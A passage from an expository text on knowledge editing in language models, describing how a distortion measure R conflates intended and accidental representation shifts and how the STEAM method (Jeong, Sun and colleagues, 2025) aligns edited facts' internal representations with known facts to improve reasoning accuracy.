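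Their result makes it harder to use R as a measure of harm. When an edit gives a woman a new husband, the representations of her family may need to move for the related answers to change correctly. R measures both this movement and accidental movement as distortion.

The representation of an edited fact can also end up in the wrong place while its neighbours stay where they are. In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in London, and compared how the models processed this fact with how they processed facts they already knew about London. The representations of the edited fact followed a separate path through the layers. The probability of "London" rose gradually from layer to layer for known facts, but jumped in the middle layers for the edited one. Jeong and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut that bypasses the model's usual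 processing.

Their remedy, STEAM, averages the representations of up to 64 known facts that share the new answer. While the editor searches for $v_*$, an extra penalty pulls the edited fact's representations in layers 13 to 17 toward this average. This raised accuracy on questions that require reasoning with the new fact by 1.0 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on the model and editor, and left accuracy on neighbouring facts almost unchanged. The largest gain was in Llama 3 8B, which rose from 41.7% to 47.4%. It still failed more than half of these questions, even with the edited fact's representation closer to those of related facts.
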